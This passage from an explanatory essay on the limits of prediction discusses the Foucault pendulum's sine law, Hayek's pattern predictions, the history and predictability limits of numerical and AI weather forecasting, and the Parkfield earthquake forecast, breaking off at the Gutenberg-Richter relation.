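Anywhere else the wire is at an angle to the Earth's axis, and only part of the rotation twists the floor around the wire. To find that part, draw the rate of rotation as an arrow along the axis, with length Ω = 360 degrees per sidereal day. Large rotations about different axes do not add up like arrows, as anyone can check by turning a book twice in one order and then in the other. Very small ones do, and so do rates of rotation. At latitude φ the axis makes an angle φ with the ground, so the arrow splits into two parts:

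Ω sin φ about the vertical, and Ω cos φ about a horizontal line pointing north.

The horizontal part tips the floor, so that its eastern edge sinks and the stars rise there, but it does not twist the floor. Its effect on a ball moving horizontally is to make the ball very slightly lighter or heavier. Only the vertical part turns the line of the swing, and since neither the latitude nor the Earth's speed changes noticeably during the day, the small angles add up to

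turning rate = 360° × sin φ per sidereal day.

Foucault arrived at the sine largely by intuition and asked mathematicians for a rigorous proof, which Jacques Binet supplied the same year.

| Place | Latitude | Sine | Degrees per hour | Time for a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Pole | 90° | 1 | 15.04 | 23 h 56 min |
| Paris (Panthéon) | 48.8° | 0.753 | 11.3 | 31 h 47 min |
| Pittsburgh | 40.4° | 0.649 | 9.76 | 36 h 54 min |
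| Equator | 0° | 0 | 0 | never |

South of the equator the line turns counter-clockwise.

### A prediction without a starting state

The ball's weight, the length of the wire and the width of the swing do not appear in the formula. Zimmermann (2022), in *An Alternative Treatment of the Foucault Pendulum*, shows why. For small swings, the ball's horizontal motion as seen from the floor obeys

acceleration = −(g/L) r − 2Ω sin φ (ẑ × v)

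where r is the ball's displacement from its resting point, v its velocity, L the length of the wire, g the strength of gravity and ẑ an arrow pointing straight up. The first term pulls the ball back to the middle. The second, the Coriolis effect, deflects it to the right in the northern hemisphere. The ball's mass multiplied every term and has cancelled. Now describe the same motion from a platform that turns clockwise at the rate Ω sin φ. The second term disappears, apart from corrections too small to matter, and what remains is an ordinary pendulum. Gravity and the length of the wire settle how fast the ball goes back and forth, and they have no effect on how fast the line turns.

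This is a structural prediction, meaning that it follows from how the system is built and does not require knowing its detailed state. Someone who had never seen the Panthéon could have calculated the rate from the building's latitude. The prediction would not have changed if Foucault had used another ball or started the swing in another direction. The same calculation would work on Mars, with the Martian day in place of ours.

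The sine law cannot predict where the ball will be at noon next Tuesday. That depends on the moment of release and the exact duration of each swing, which is about 16.4 seconds. If the 67-metre steel wire is one degree Celsius warmer than the forecaster assumed, it will be about 0.8 millimetres longer, and each swing will take a ten-thousandth of a second longer. After a week and about 37,000 swings, the ball will be 3.6 seconds late, near the middle of its path when it should be at the end. In practice, the air would stop the ball days earlier unless someone kept restarting it. The line of the swing should turn five full circles plus about 103 degrees in that week, whatever the temperature.

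### When the swing turns by itself

Real pendulums often turn at the wrong rate, because the ball rarely swings in a perfectly straight line. It usually drifts a little to the side and traces a long, thin ellipse. The pull towards the middle is slightly weaker at the ends of a wide swing than simple theory assumes, so the ball reaches its farthest point a little late, and that point creeps forward on each lap. The ellipse turns in the direction in which the ball goes round it, and would do so even if the Earth stood still. The rate is approximately

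(3/8) × (ab/L²) × √(g/L)

where a is half the ellipse's length, b half its width, and √(g/L) the frequency of the swing in radians per second.

On a 67-metre pendulum with a = 3 metres and b = 1 centimetre, the ellipse turns about 0.2 degrees an hour, less than a fiftieth of the Earth's effect in Paris. On a one-metre pendulum with a = 10 centimetres and b = 5 millimetres, it turns about 120 degrees an hour, more than ten times the Earth's effect, and can turn in either direction. An ellipse of the same size turns 37,000 times faster on the short wire than on the long one.

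The sine law also holds for the short pendulum, but an experimenter with only that one would have trouble discovering it. If the ellipse went randomly one way or the other on each launch, the Earth's effect would take about 450 launches to stand out from the noise. If some flaw in the wire always favoured the same direction, no number of launches would be enough.

Foucault knew that the launch mattered. In *Physical Demonstration of the Earth's Motion of Rotation* (1851) he describes tying the ball back with a silk thread, waiting until it hung still, and then burning the thread, so that no hand touched the ball. Even this leaves a small ellipse, because a ball at rest relative to the turning floor is moving slightly sideways with it. Zimmermann calculates that for a 30-metre pendulum swinging 0.9 metres to either side, the ellipse has a half-width of less than a tenth of a millimetre, and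 that the half-width would have to be a quarter of a metre to match the Earth's effect at 45 degrees latitude.

The ellipse then grows and typically spoils the motion after about an hour. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes explained why in his 1879 doctoral thesis. If the support is slightly uneven, the pendulum swings a little faster in one horizontal direction than in the other, and the two motions slip out of step. He used this analysis to find and correct the unevenness in his own apparatus.

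The problem appears much sooner in a short pendulum. In *A Short Foucault Pendulum Free of Ellipsoidal Precession*, Schumacher and Tarbet (2009) describe a three-metre pendulum they built in Pittsburgh. They could launch it so that its elliptical path had a half-width well under a millimetre, but within two or three minutes the ellipse was turning the plane of swing faster than the Earth's rotation was. The main cause was an invisible unevenness in the fibre, which they identified by rotating the fibre while changing nothing else.

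Experimenters can damp the sideways motion, which is fastest at the ends of the swing. Some fit a ring, called Charron's ring, around the wire near the top, and others let the ball scrape a metal plate. Schumacher and Tarbet put a magnet in the ball and an aluminium ring below the ends of its path. The moving magnet sets up electric currents in the ring, which slow the ball. This kept the half-width of the path below 5 millimetres, which was not enough, since a half-width of 3.9 millimetres would already have an effect as large as the Earth's.

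They solved the rest of the problem with the push that every small pendulum needs to keep going. An electromagnet pushed the ball outwards shortly after it passed the centre. A ball moving in an ellipse passes slightly to one side of the centre, so the push also drives it a little further to that side. At the right moment, this sideways push cancels the turning that the ellipse causes. A wider ellipse turns faster but also gets a bigger sideways push, so the right moment is the same for every width. Their theory predicted 178 milliseconds after the ball passed the centre, and 180 worked. Over several days the pendulum turned at 9.85 ± 0.15 degrees an hour, against a predicted 9.76. When they pushed about 20 per cent too early, the rate again depended on the ellipse.

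Schumacher and Tarbet never learned to predict the ellipse. They arranged the experiment so that they didn't have to.

### Hayek's patterns

Economists can seldom rebuild their system to remove the noise. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that they must often settle for predictions like Foucault's, usually without numerical values. His example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't know these things, so we can't predict the result, however well we understand the game. But we can soon tell which game is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called forecasts of this sort "pattern predictions".

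Hayek's main example was prices. Economists can write equations for how supply and demand determine every price in a market, but the solution depends on what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own affairs, and no observer can collect all that. Hayek therefore saw the limit as noise, and thought a computer could calculate the prices if it had the facts. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, calls this the data problem and argues that his other writings imply a theory problem as well. An economist's model may leave out something that matters, perhaps from another discipline, and then even complete data would not give an exact forecast.

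Physicists also lack the details of many systems, but can often predict them very well. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, gives the example of air in a room, where nobody can follow the molecules but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. Sornette thinks the right level of description would make much of social life predictable too. Hayek argued that averages can stand in for the details of a gas but not for those of a market, because a market depends on who is connected to whom and averages lose that information. Sornette's evidence includes his group's warnings before the American housing peak of 2006 and some Chinese share-price falls. The essay doesn't mention how many of the group's warnings were false alarms, so it is hard to know how much the successes prove.

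A more basic objection is that pattern predictions may be too weak to test. The sine law rules out every turning rate but one at each latitude, and people in at least 25 American cities repeated the experiment in the summer of 1851. A prediction that markets tend to bring supply and demand into balance rules out very little. Hayek's theory blamed unemployment on wages and prices that differed from those that would balance the market. He conceded that economists cannot test this theory statistically because nobody can observe the balancing prices. Since he still called it the correct explanation, a critic could fairly ask what would have changed his mind.

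Hayek replied that pattern predictions can turn out false. For example, he said his theory would be wrong if the money supply stayed constant and a general rise in wages did not cause unemployment. He admitted that such predictions were a "second best", but he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact figures that were probably false. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* defends him on the logic. Supporters of any theory can explain away an awkward result, as astronomers did for decades with Mercury, so a prediction only needs to rule out something observers could see happen.

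The logic seems right but, as Hayek acknowledged, bad theories of complex systems are hard to get rid of in practice. Many things besides wages affect unemployment, and any of them could hide a failure of his theory or imitate a success, much as a flawed fibre can with a pendulum. Schumacher and Tarbet could turn the fibre round and try again, but an economist cannot run the same year twice with different wages. A pattern prediction in economics therefore has to be bold enough to show through the noise. Milton Friedman made such a prediction in 1967, when he warned that governments could not keep unemployment down for long by accepting steady inflation.

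## Weather

Much like Hayek's economists, meteorologists have the equations but can't collect all the facts needed to solve them exactly. They still publish numerical forecasts several times a day, and they find out within a week or two how wrong they were.

In 1904, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes set out a method for forecasting the weather from the laws of physics. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) describes its two steps. Forecasters first establish the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then use physical laws to calculate its state a little later. They repeat the second step to extend the forecast. Seven quantities describe the air at each point: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions. Seven equations link them: Newton's law of motion in each direction, the conservation of mass,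 energy and water, and the law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and density.

Forecasters at the British Meteorological Office kept an index of old weather maps. They looked for one that resembled the current one and assumed that the weather would develop as it had then. This method relied on repetition, as eclipse prediction from the saros cycle did, but weather has no reliable cycle. Lewis Fry Richardson, who joined the Office in 1913, objected that astronomers had long since given up this approach. He wrote that a particular arrangement of stars and planets "never occurs twice", yet the Nautical Almanac predicts their positions very accurately.

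### Richardson's forecast

Richardson tried Bjerknes's method by hand. He used balloon and barometer readings from the morning of 20 May 1910 to calculate how the air at two points in Germany should have changed over six hours. The forecast consisted of twenty numbers and took him about two years, according to *Richardson's forecast*, a chapter of Lynch's book on the subject. He worked with a slide rule and did every calculation twice, when he was not driving ambulances on the Western Front.

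Richardson's calculation gave a rise in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the measured pressure had hardly changed. The highest and lowest pressures ever measured at sea level are only about 214 hPa apart. He published the result in 1922, called it a "glaring error" and blamed the wind measurements.

A small error in the measured wind can easily produce a large error in the calculated change in pressure. Suppose wind enters one side of a square of land 200 kilometres across at 10 metres per second and leaves the other side at the same speed, but the measurements put the outgoing wind at 9 metres per second at every height. The calculated mass of air over the square then grows by five millionths every second. At a surface pressure of 1,000 hPa, that adds 108 hPa in six hours, whereas a typical real change is about 2 hPa.

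Real pressure changes are small because the flows of air into and out of a region nearly cancel. Outside the tropics, the push from high pressure towards low nearly balances the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation, so the wind blows mostly along lines of equal pressure. Richardson's data were far from this balance, so his equations produced huge, fast pressure waves, as a real atmosphere in that state would have done. The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had already shown in 1904, in work Richardson seems not to have read, that pressure forecasts of this kind were likely to be ridiculous. Margules concluded that forecasting the weather was immoral and bad for a meteorologist's character.

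Lynch later wrote a computer program that followed Richardson's method as closely as possible. It gave 145.4 hPa, so Richardson's arithmetic was essentially right. Lynch then passed the starting data through a filter that removes fast waves, changed nothing else, and got a fall of 0.9 hPa. An earlier filter, which Lynch described in *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast* (1999), had given 3 hPa, which is also realistic.

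Richardson was therefore right that the starting state had spoilt the forecast. But he blamed the errors largely on the balloon stations being too few and too far apart. Closer stations would have made things worse, because the same error in the wind produces a larger apparent pile-up of air over a shorter distance. Lynch corrected the measurements without new observations, using a structural understanding of the atmosphere, namely that it is nearly always in balance.

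### A day per decade

In 1950 a team led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts, on a machine called ENIAC. Charney had simplified the equations to exclude fast waves. The team made four 24-hour forecasts, and each took about 24 hours to compute. The forecasts got the broad pattern of air flow roughly right.

Since then the useful range of forecasts has grown by about a day per decade. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), a five-day forecast is now as good as a one-day forecast was in 1982. Kalnay, Mote and Da's textbook *Earth System Modeling, Data Assimilation and Predictability* reports that American 36-hour forecasts of the flow at the level with half the atmosphere's mass below it have been "perfect" since 1999 by a standard from the 1950s. Under that standard, a perfect forecast differs from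 the later weather map by no more than two experts' maps drawn from the same balloon readings would differ from each other.

Lynch credits four developments: a better theory of which motions matter, balloon and later satellite observations, stable computing methods, and faster computers. Only the second is purely about measurement. Even a forecast's starting state comes partly from theory, because forecasters combine new observations with their previous forecast, a procedure called data assimilation. Suppose the last forecast gives 12 degrees for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 10, with a typical error of 2. The best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared error, which gives 11.6 degrees with a typical error of 0.9. Over an ocean with few instruments, the estimate relies mostly on the previous forecast, so a better model also gives a better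 starting state.

Meteorologists know the laws of air and heat, but their computers solve them only approximately. Thunderstorms and most clouds are smaller than a global model's grid boxes, so modellers represent their average effect with partly empirical formulas. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call these formulas the leading source of structural uncertainty in physical models.

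### Lorenz's two results

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded the numbers to three decimal places. After a couple of simulated months the new weather had nothing in common with the old. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the same behaviour in a system of just three equations, a simplified account of a fluid heated from below:

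dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x measures how fast the fluid turns over, and y and z describe the temperature differences within it. The equations contain no randomness, but a small error in the starting values doubles on average about every 0.77 time units.

Lorenz also found a way to recognise such systems from their behaviour. A system that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences died out, it would then repeat its earlier course indefinitely. The weather never settles into such a cycle, apart from the daily and yearly ones, so similar weather maps must lead to different weather. This also explains why the index of old maps was of so little use.

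The 1963 result does not limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. By the doubling formula in the first section, someone with good enough instruments could forecast the three-equation system as far ahead as they liked. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the range at which forecasts fail cannot be determined from instability alone.

The finite limit comes from a second argument, in Lorenz (1969), *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. The atmosphere contains eddies of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres wide down to gusts that lift a leaf. An error in the small eddies disturbs those twice their size, which disturb larger ones in turn. Each step takes roughly as long as an eddy takes to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, speed grows as the cube root of size, so

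time for one step ∝ size ÷ size^(1/3) = size^(2/3)

Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose that forecasters can observe eddies down to 100 kilometres, and that observing down to 50 would give them ten more hours of useful forecast. Further improvements would then bring the following:

| Smallest eddies observed | Hours gained by this halving | Total hours gained |
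|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 25 km | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 12.5 km | 4.0 | 20.3 |
| 6.3 km | 2.5 | 22.8 |
| 3.1 km | 1.6 | 24.3 |
| about 100 m (ten halvings) | 0.2 | 26.8 |

The total cannot exceed 10 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or 27 hours. Instruments that tracked every movement of air on Earth would add less than three hours to the forecast possible with instruments that tracked eddies of three kilometres. Lorenz concluded that such a system is "observationally indistinguishable" from one that is partly random, even though its laws are deterministic.

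The argument depends on how speed varies with size. If speed grew in proportion to size, every eddy would take the same time to turn over, each halving would add another ten hours, and there would be no limit. Large motions in the real atmosphere come close to this, and speed follows Lorenz's cube root of size only below about 400 kilometres. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the usual criticism, that Lorenz combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that doesn't suit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) question whether small errors matter so much in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, they found the largest uncertainties in the longest waves, and they suggested that large-scale errors may often limit such forecasts.

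Detailed simulations show errors climbing in this way. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) describe three stages. Tiny differences first grow extremely fast inside thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical simulations no longer match. Waves and outflowing air then carry the differences farther. Finally, the differences grow within the large weather systems, and after about two weeks the two simulations have different weather everywhere. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this whole process, not for the simple doubling of 1963.

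Today's forecasts mostly skip the first two stages because their starting states already contain much larger errors, which double about once a day in the big weather systems. Selz and colleagues estimated earlier that these starting errors would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect became the main limit on forecasts. Until then, each halving of the starting errors extends the forecast by about a day.

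The two-week estimate predates the 1969 argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and others, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. Later simulations with physical models have put the limit of predictability at about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days within them.

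### AI forecasts

Since 2022 several AI models have matched or beaten physical models. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast are neural networks, large formulas that engineers tune until they reproduce a set of examples. The examples come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each network predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, without being given the equations of motion. Feeding the prediction back in extends the forecast.

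Meteorologists often score forecasts by the anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the forecast's departures from the normal weather for the date match the departures that actually occurred. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a forecast is useful down to 0.6. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the flow about 5.5 kilometres up stay above 0.6 for 9.3 days, and those of a similar model they trained do so for 9.1 days. Pangu-Weather slightly outperformed ECMWF's physical model when it came out in 2023, so the physical model's useful range was presumably a little shorter.

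Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that AI models now beat the best physical models up to ten days ahead on common measures of error and, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. According to Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, AI models have also begun to rival physical models about a month ahead, where forecasters can only give probabilities.

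Average scores can make AI weather models look better than they are. Engineers train many of them to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average over all the cases the forecaster cannot tell apart, the m(X) of the first section. If a storm is equally likely to hit Rotterdam or Hamburg, the average is a half-strength storm over each, which will not happen. Single AI forecasts therefore tend to be too smooth and to underestimate the strongest winds and heaviest rain.

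### From one forecast to fifty

Forecasters can represent the storm better by running the model many times to produce an ensemble. ECMWF's physical ensemble has 50 runs, called members. Each starts from a slightly different state, with differences about as large as the likely errors in the observations, and modellers also vary the uncertain formulas for clouds and other small processes. In the example, the storm would reach Rotterdam in about 25 members and Hamburg in about 25, so the forecaster would give each city a 50 per cent chance. Some newer AI models produce an ensemble from a single starting state by adding random numbers inside the network.

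It takes many forecasts to show that a probability of this kind is wrong. Forecasters call an ensemble well calibrated if rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days for which it gave a 30 per cent chance. An ensemble whose members are too alike is overconfident. Chen and colleagues ran four AI ensembles for five days from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America, and compared them with ECMWF's physical ensemble. In weather patterns thousands of kilometres across, the AI ensembles' members drifted apart at a realistic rate. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM, one of the AI ensembles, started with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's spread, and its spread stayed smaller throughout the run.

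The spread also varies from day to day. In some weather all fifty members still agree a week ahead, while in other weather they diverge after three days, so the forecaster knows in advance which forecasts to trust. Averaging the members cancels some of their errors, and earlier research that Vonich and Hakim cite found skill in ensemble forecasts up to about 23 days ahead. The two-week limit still applies to single forecasts. By day 23, the members have different weather systems in different places, and the ensemble can show only that some conditions, such as a warmer or wetter spell than usual, are slightly more likely.

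### Skill at thirty days

Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead a single forecast could go if the starting state were as good as possible. They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a given day, compared the forecast with what had happened, and calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the errors. They repeated this up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

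Tuning the starting states cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 by 86 per cent on average, and by 77 per cent in the worst case. The average cut makes the typical error a little over 60 per cent smaller. For 61 of the dates, the state was tuned against 32 days of weather using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts were useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days, and were still measurably better than the untuned forecasts at 33 days.

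No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the tuning requires the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem, which looks hard. Their average correction, which strengthens the circulation of rising and sinking air in the tropics, can be worked out from past cases, but applying it alone reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from corrections specific to the day. The corrections also had to be very precise. With 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, tuning against more than 14 days of weather brought little further gain.

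They argue that the result still counts against a two-week limit, because the usual theory implies that no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that point. But it's not clear that the theory implies this. Lorenz asked how quickly two almost identical states diverge. If the atmosphere is deterministic, there is always one starting state that leads to the weather that actually follows, and a forecaster who had that state and a perfect model could forecast indefinitely. The limit arises because no measurement is precise enough to distinguish that state from nearly identical ones.

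The tuned states might also reduce error by compensating for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the tuned states to Pangu-Weather. If the states were only closer to the truth, they should have helped both models about equally. At four days they reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent on average and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, its largest gain at any range. Some of the gap has other causes, since Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from and works on a finer grid. Even so, Vonich and Hakim accept that the tuned states contain both better information about the atmosphere and corrections for GraphCast's own errors.

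### Starting state or model?

A weather forecast can fail because its starting state is wrong or because its model is wrong, an ambiguity astronomers also faced with Uranus and Mercury. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two sources of error in GraphCast, using 36 dates in 2017. Over ten days, tuning only the starting state cut the squared error by 79 per cent, slightly altering only the network cut it by 76 per cent, and doing both cut it by 80 per cent. Shifting the correction from one to the other hardly changed the error, so a good fit to the weather could not show which of the two had been wrong.

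They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. At each step the program kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. If the change helped only GraphCast, the program altered GraphCast's network instead. The reasoning is that correcting a real error in the starting state should help any decent model, not just the one whose quirks the change might be offsetting.

| Average cut in error over ten days, from the tuned starting state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
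|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

These figures are for the typical error, not the squared error, in the flow at about 5.5 kilometres. With the referee, GraphCast gained much less from the new starting states and Pangu-Weather gained more. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge of the atmosphere had therefore been a correction for GraphCast's faults. The remaining improvement is probably closer to the truth, but both models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors. When Vonich and Hakim allowed the network a different correction for each day of the forecast, the squared error fell by 87 per cent, but they could not tell how much of this was real correction and how much was overfitting. They now doubt that their earlier 30-day result is evidence for a longer limit of predictability.

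### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig had a more direct reason for doubt. They ran six AI models and ICON, a physical model that the German Weather Service helped to develop, from sets of starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON's most detailed version, which simulates thunderstorms directly, the squared differences in wind between runs grew about a hundred-thousandfold in the first twelve hours, mainly where it was raining.

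None of the AI models reproduced this fast early growth in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, the differences grew at the slow rate of large weather systems from the start, however small they were. If these two models were right, good enough measurements would allow forecasts any distance ahead, as in Lorenz's three equations. In others, including GraphCast, the differences did grow fast at first, but evenly over the globe instead of following the rain. Selz and Craig traced this growth to rounding errors in the graphics chips on which the models run. When they ran two of these models on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared.

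As the starting errors shrank towards zero, the range of ICON's forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. GraphCast's range levelled off at about 15 days on graphics chips and 17 on ordinary processors, but rounding error caused this limit, so we can learn nothing about the atmosphere from it. Skilful 30-day forecasts in GraphCast are therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead, because the model lacks the process that is thought to set the limit.

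Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that errors in small eddies may have little effect on large ones, if a model without the fast early error growth can follow the real weather for a month. Selz and Craig trust the physical models more on this question, and the case for those models seems stronger, since ICON's errors grow by a mechanism that meteorologists understand and the 30-day result may be partly overfitting. But ICON is also only a model, and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change to check its result.

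None of this makes the AI models worse at ordinary forecasting. Current errors in the starting conditions are so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters, and errors of that size grow at a realistic rate in the AI models.

### Forecasting without the equations

Richardson had good reason to reject forecasting from old weather maps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that finding a close match for the whole state of the atmosphere would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models can forecast after training on about 40 years. They do not need a match for the whole globe, because what a network learns from a storm over one continent can apply to similar storms elsewhere, and the network learns a smooth rule that covers the cases between its examples.

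Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a further reason in the training data. ERA5 contains no eddies smaller than a few tens of kilometres, and most models learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. The team tested the effect of such gaps in a toy atmosphere that Lorenz devised later, with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. They trained twelve identical networks on records of it that varied in completeness. The networks trained on the complete record reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. Those trained only on occasional snapshots of the large variables did not, but they forecast those variables about seven times more accurately.

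Huawei had trained separate versions of Pangu-Weather on different time steps, which allowed a similar test on the real atmosphere. Forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, and those from the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. A network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small eddies without tracking each one, so it avoids the errors that tracking them introduces.

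Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the same coarse data to train a network to work out yesterday's weather from today's, and it was useful for 6.5 days into the past. This is practically impossible with the physical equations, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states, and small errors grow explosively when the calculation runs in reverse. The networks have learned a simplified atmosphere in which the direction of time matters less than it does in the real one. Like Ptolemy's circles, this simplified atmosphere gives very good predictions of what it was fitted to predict.

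An AI model can forecast without explicit equations, at least for weather that resembles the past 40 years. Beucler and colleagues doubt that meteorologists as a whole can do without them. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running a physical model and correcting it with observations, and most AI forecasts start from an estimate of the atmosphere's state that a physical model helped to produce. Some newer systems learn directly from observations, but they still depend on data products with physics built into them.

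Physical models also seem to cope better with unprecedented weather. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models can do worse than physical ones on record-breaking extremes, when lives are most likely to depend on the forecast. The problem is larger for climate models, which predict how the statistics of weather will change as greenhouse gases accumulate, because no record covers those future conditions. Beucler and colleagues therefore want climate models that use AI to take the gases as explicit inputs, which researchers can vary one at a time, and to be tested on conditions outside their training data.

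## Earthquakes

Earthquakes are physical events like eclipses, and people's beliefs don't affect when they happen, but nobody can reliably predict when and where a large one will strike. Meteorologists can measure the air before they forecast the weather, but seismologists can't get the similar measurements they would need of rock several kilometres underground. An essay from AIER, an American economics institute, quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who puts earthquake prediction in the same class as parts of economics and political science because the data are noisy and the theory is underdeveloped.

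### How a fault loads and slips

The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move past each other by a few centimetres a year. At a fault between two plates, friction can hold the rock faces together while the plates keep moving, so the rock on either side bends. When the stress on the fault eventually exceeds what friction can hold, the faces slip and the bent rock springs back. The American geologist Harry Fielding Reid proposed this account, called elastic rebound, after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906.

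On some stretches of fault, friction falls as the slip gets faster, so a slip can accelerate into an earthquake. On others, friction rises with speed, and the fault creeps without large quakes. The San Andreas fault in California has both kinds. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, describe a "stuck patch" near the village of Parkfield, about 25 kilometres long and between 3 and 8 kilometres deep. To the northwest the fault creeps, and to the southeast it has been locked since a great quake in 1857. They assumed that plate motion loads the patch by 2.8 centimetres a year and that each quake releases 60 centimetres, so a quake should come about every 21 years.

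This arithmetic works only if the fault always breaks at the same stress. Surveys measure how fast the rock is bending, but not the total stress or the fault's strength. That strength depends on the kind of rock, the roughness of the fault's faces and the pressure of water in the cracks. Drillers have reached the fault at one spot near Parkfield, less than three kilometres down.

An earthquake typically relieves about 3 megapascals of stress. If that stress takes 22 years to build up, it rises by about 0.14 megapascals a year. To predict the right year, a seismologist would need to know the gap between the stress on a fault and the fault's strength to within that amount, at depths where the overlying rock exerts a pressure of 80 to 210 megapascals. Predicting the right day would require an accuracy of about 400 pascals, which is less than the stress that tides add and remove twice a day.

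### The Parkfield forecast

Quakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. Seismograms of the last three looked nearly identical, and in both 1934 and 1966 a magnitude 5.1 quake came 17 minutes before the main one. The 1934 quake came about ten years early, so Bakun and Lindh, of the United States Geological Survey (USGS), assumed it had been triggered prematurely and left it out of the line they fitted through the dates. The line pointed to January 1988, with a 95 per cent range of 5.2 years either way. Their model allowed for early quakes but not late ones, which implied that the next would come before 1993. According to the USGS, the forecast was unusually precise and confident.

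Much of that precision came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. The five gaps between earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. A standard 95 per cent range for the next gap, calculated from all five, runs from almost zero to 44 years, which puts the next earthquake between 1966 and 2010. That range includes the actual date but is too wide to be useful.

The experiment was also meant to detect signs that the fault was about to slip. In 1966 an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault had broken nine hours before the quake, perhaps because the fault was already moving. Researchers set up a laser that could detect a one-millimetre change in distances of 5 to 8 kilometres, borehole gauges that could detect the rock deforming by one part in a billion, and seismometers linked to a computer that paged the scientists on duty. By 1993 there were 28 observational networks (Michael and Langbein,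 1993, *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*).

In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 quake at Parkfield led to a public warning of a 37 per cent chance of a magnitude 6 quake within 72 hours. No such quake followed. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, call the warning a false alarm, though a quake given a 37 per cent chance should fail to occur more often than not. By the time they wrote, the deadline for the original Parkfield prediction had also passed, and they judged its 95 per cent probability over-simplified.

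The quake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. It was magnitude 6.0 and broke the expected stretch of fault, but it started at the other end and ran in the opposite direction from the quakes of 1934 and 1966. It had no foreshock, and the instruments recorded no clear warning sign. By Bakun and Lindh's arithmetic, the fault had stored about 107 centimetres of slip since 1966, yet the quake was no larger than its predecessors. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the forecast was so vague in several respects that a chance match was reasonably probable.

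The missed forecast involved both a gap in structural understanding and noise. The idea that the fault fails at a fixed stress was too simple, and outside influences of unknown size also acted on the fault. In 1983 a magnitude 6.7 quake struck 40 kilometres away, and Bakun and Lindh wrote that they did not know how it would affect the timing.

### What seismologists can forecast

Seismologists do much better with large numbers of quakes. The Gutenberg–Richter relation gives the number N of quakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period:

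log₁₀ N = a − bM

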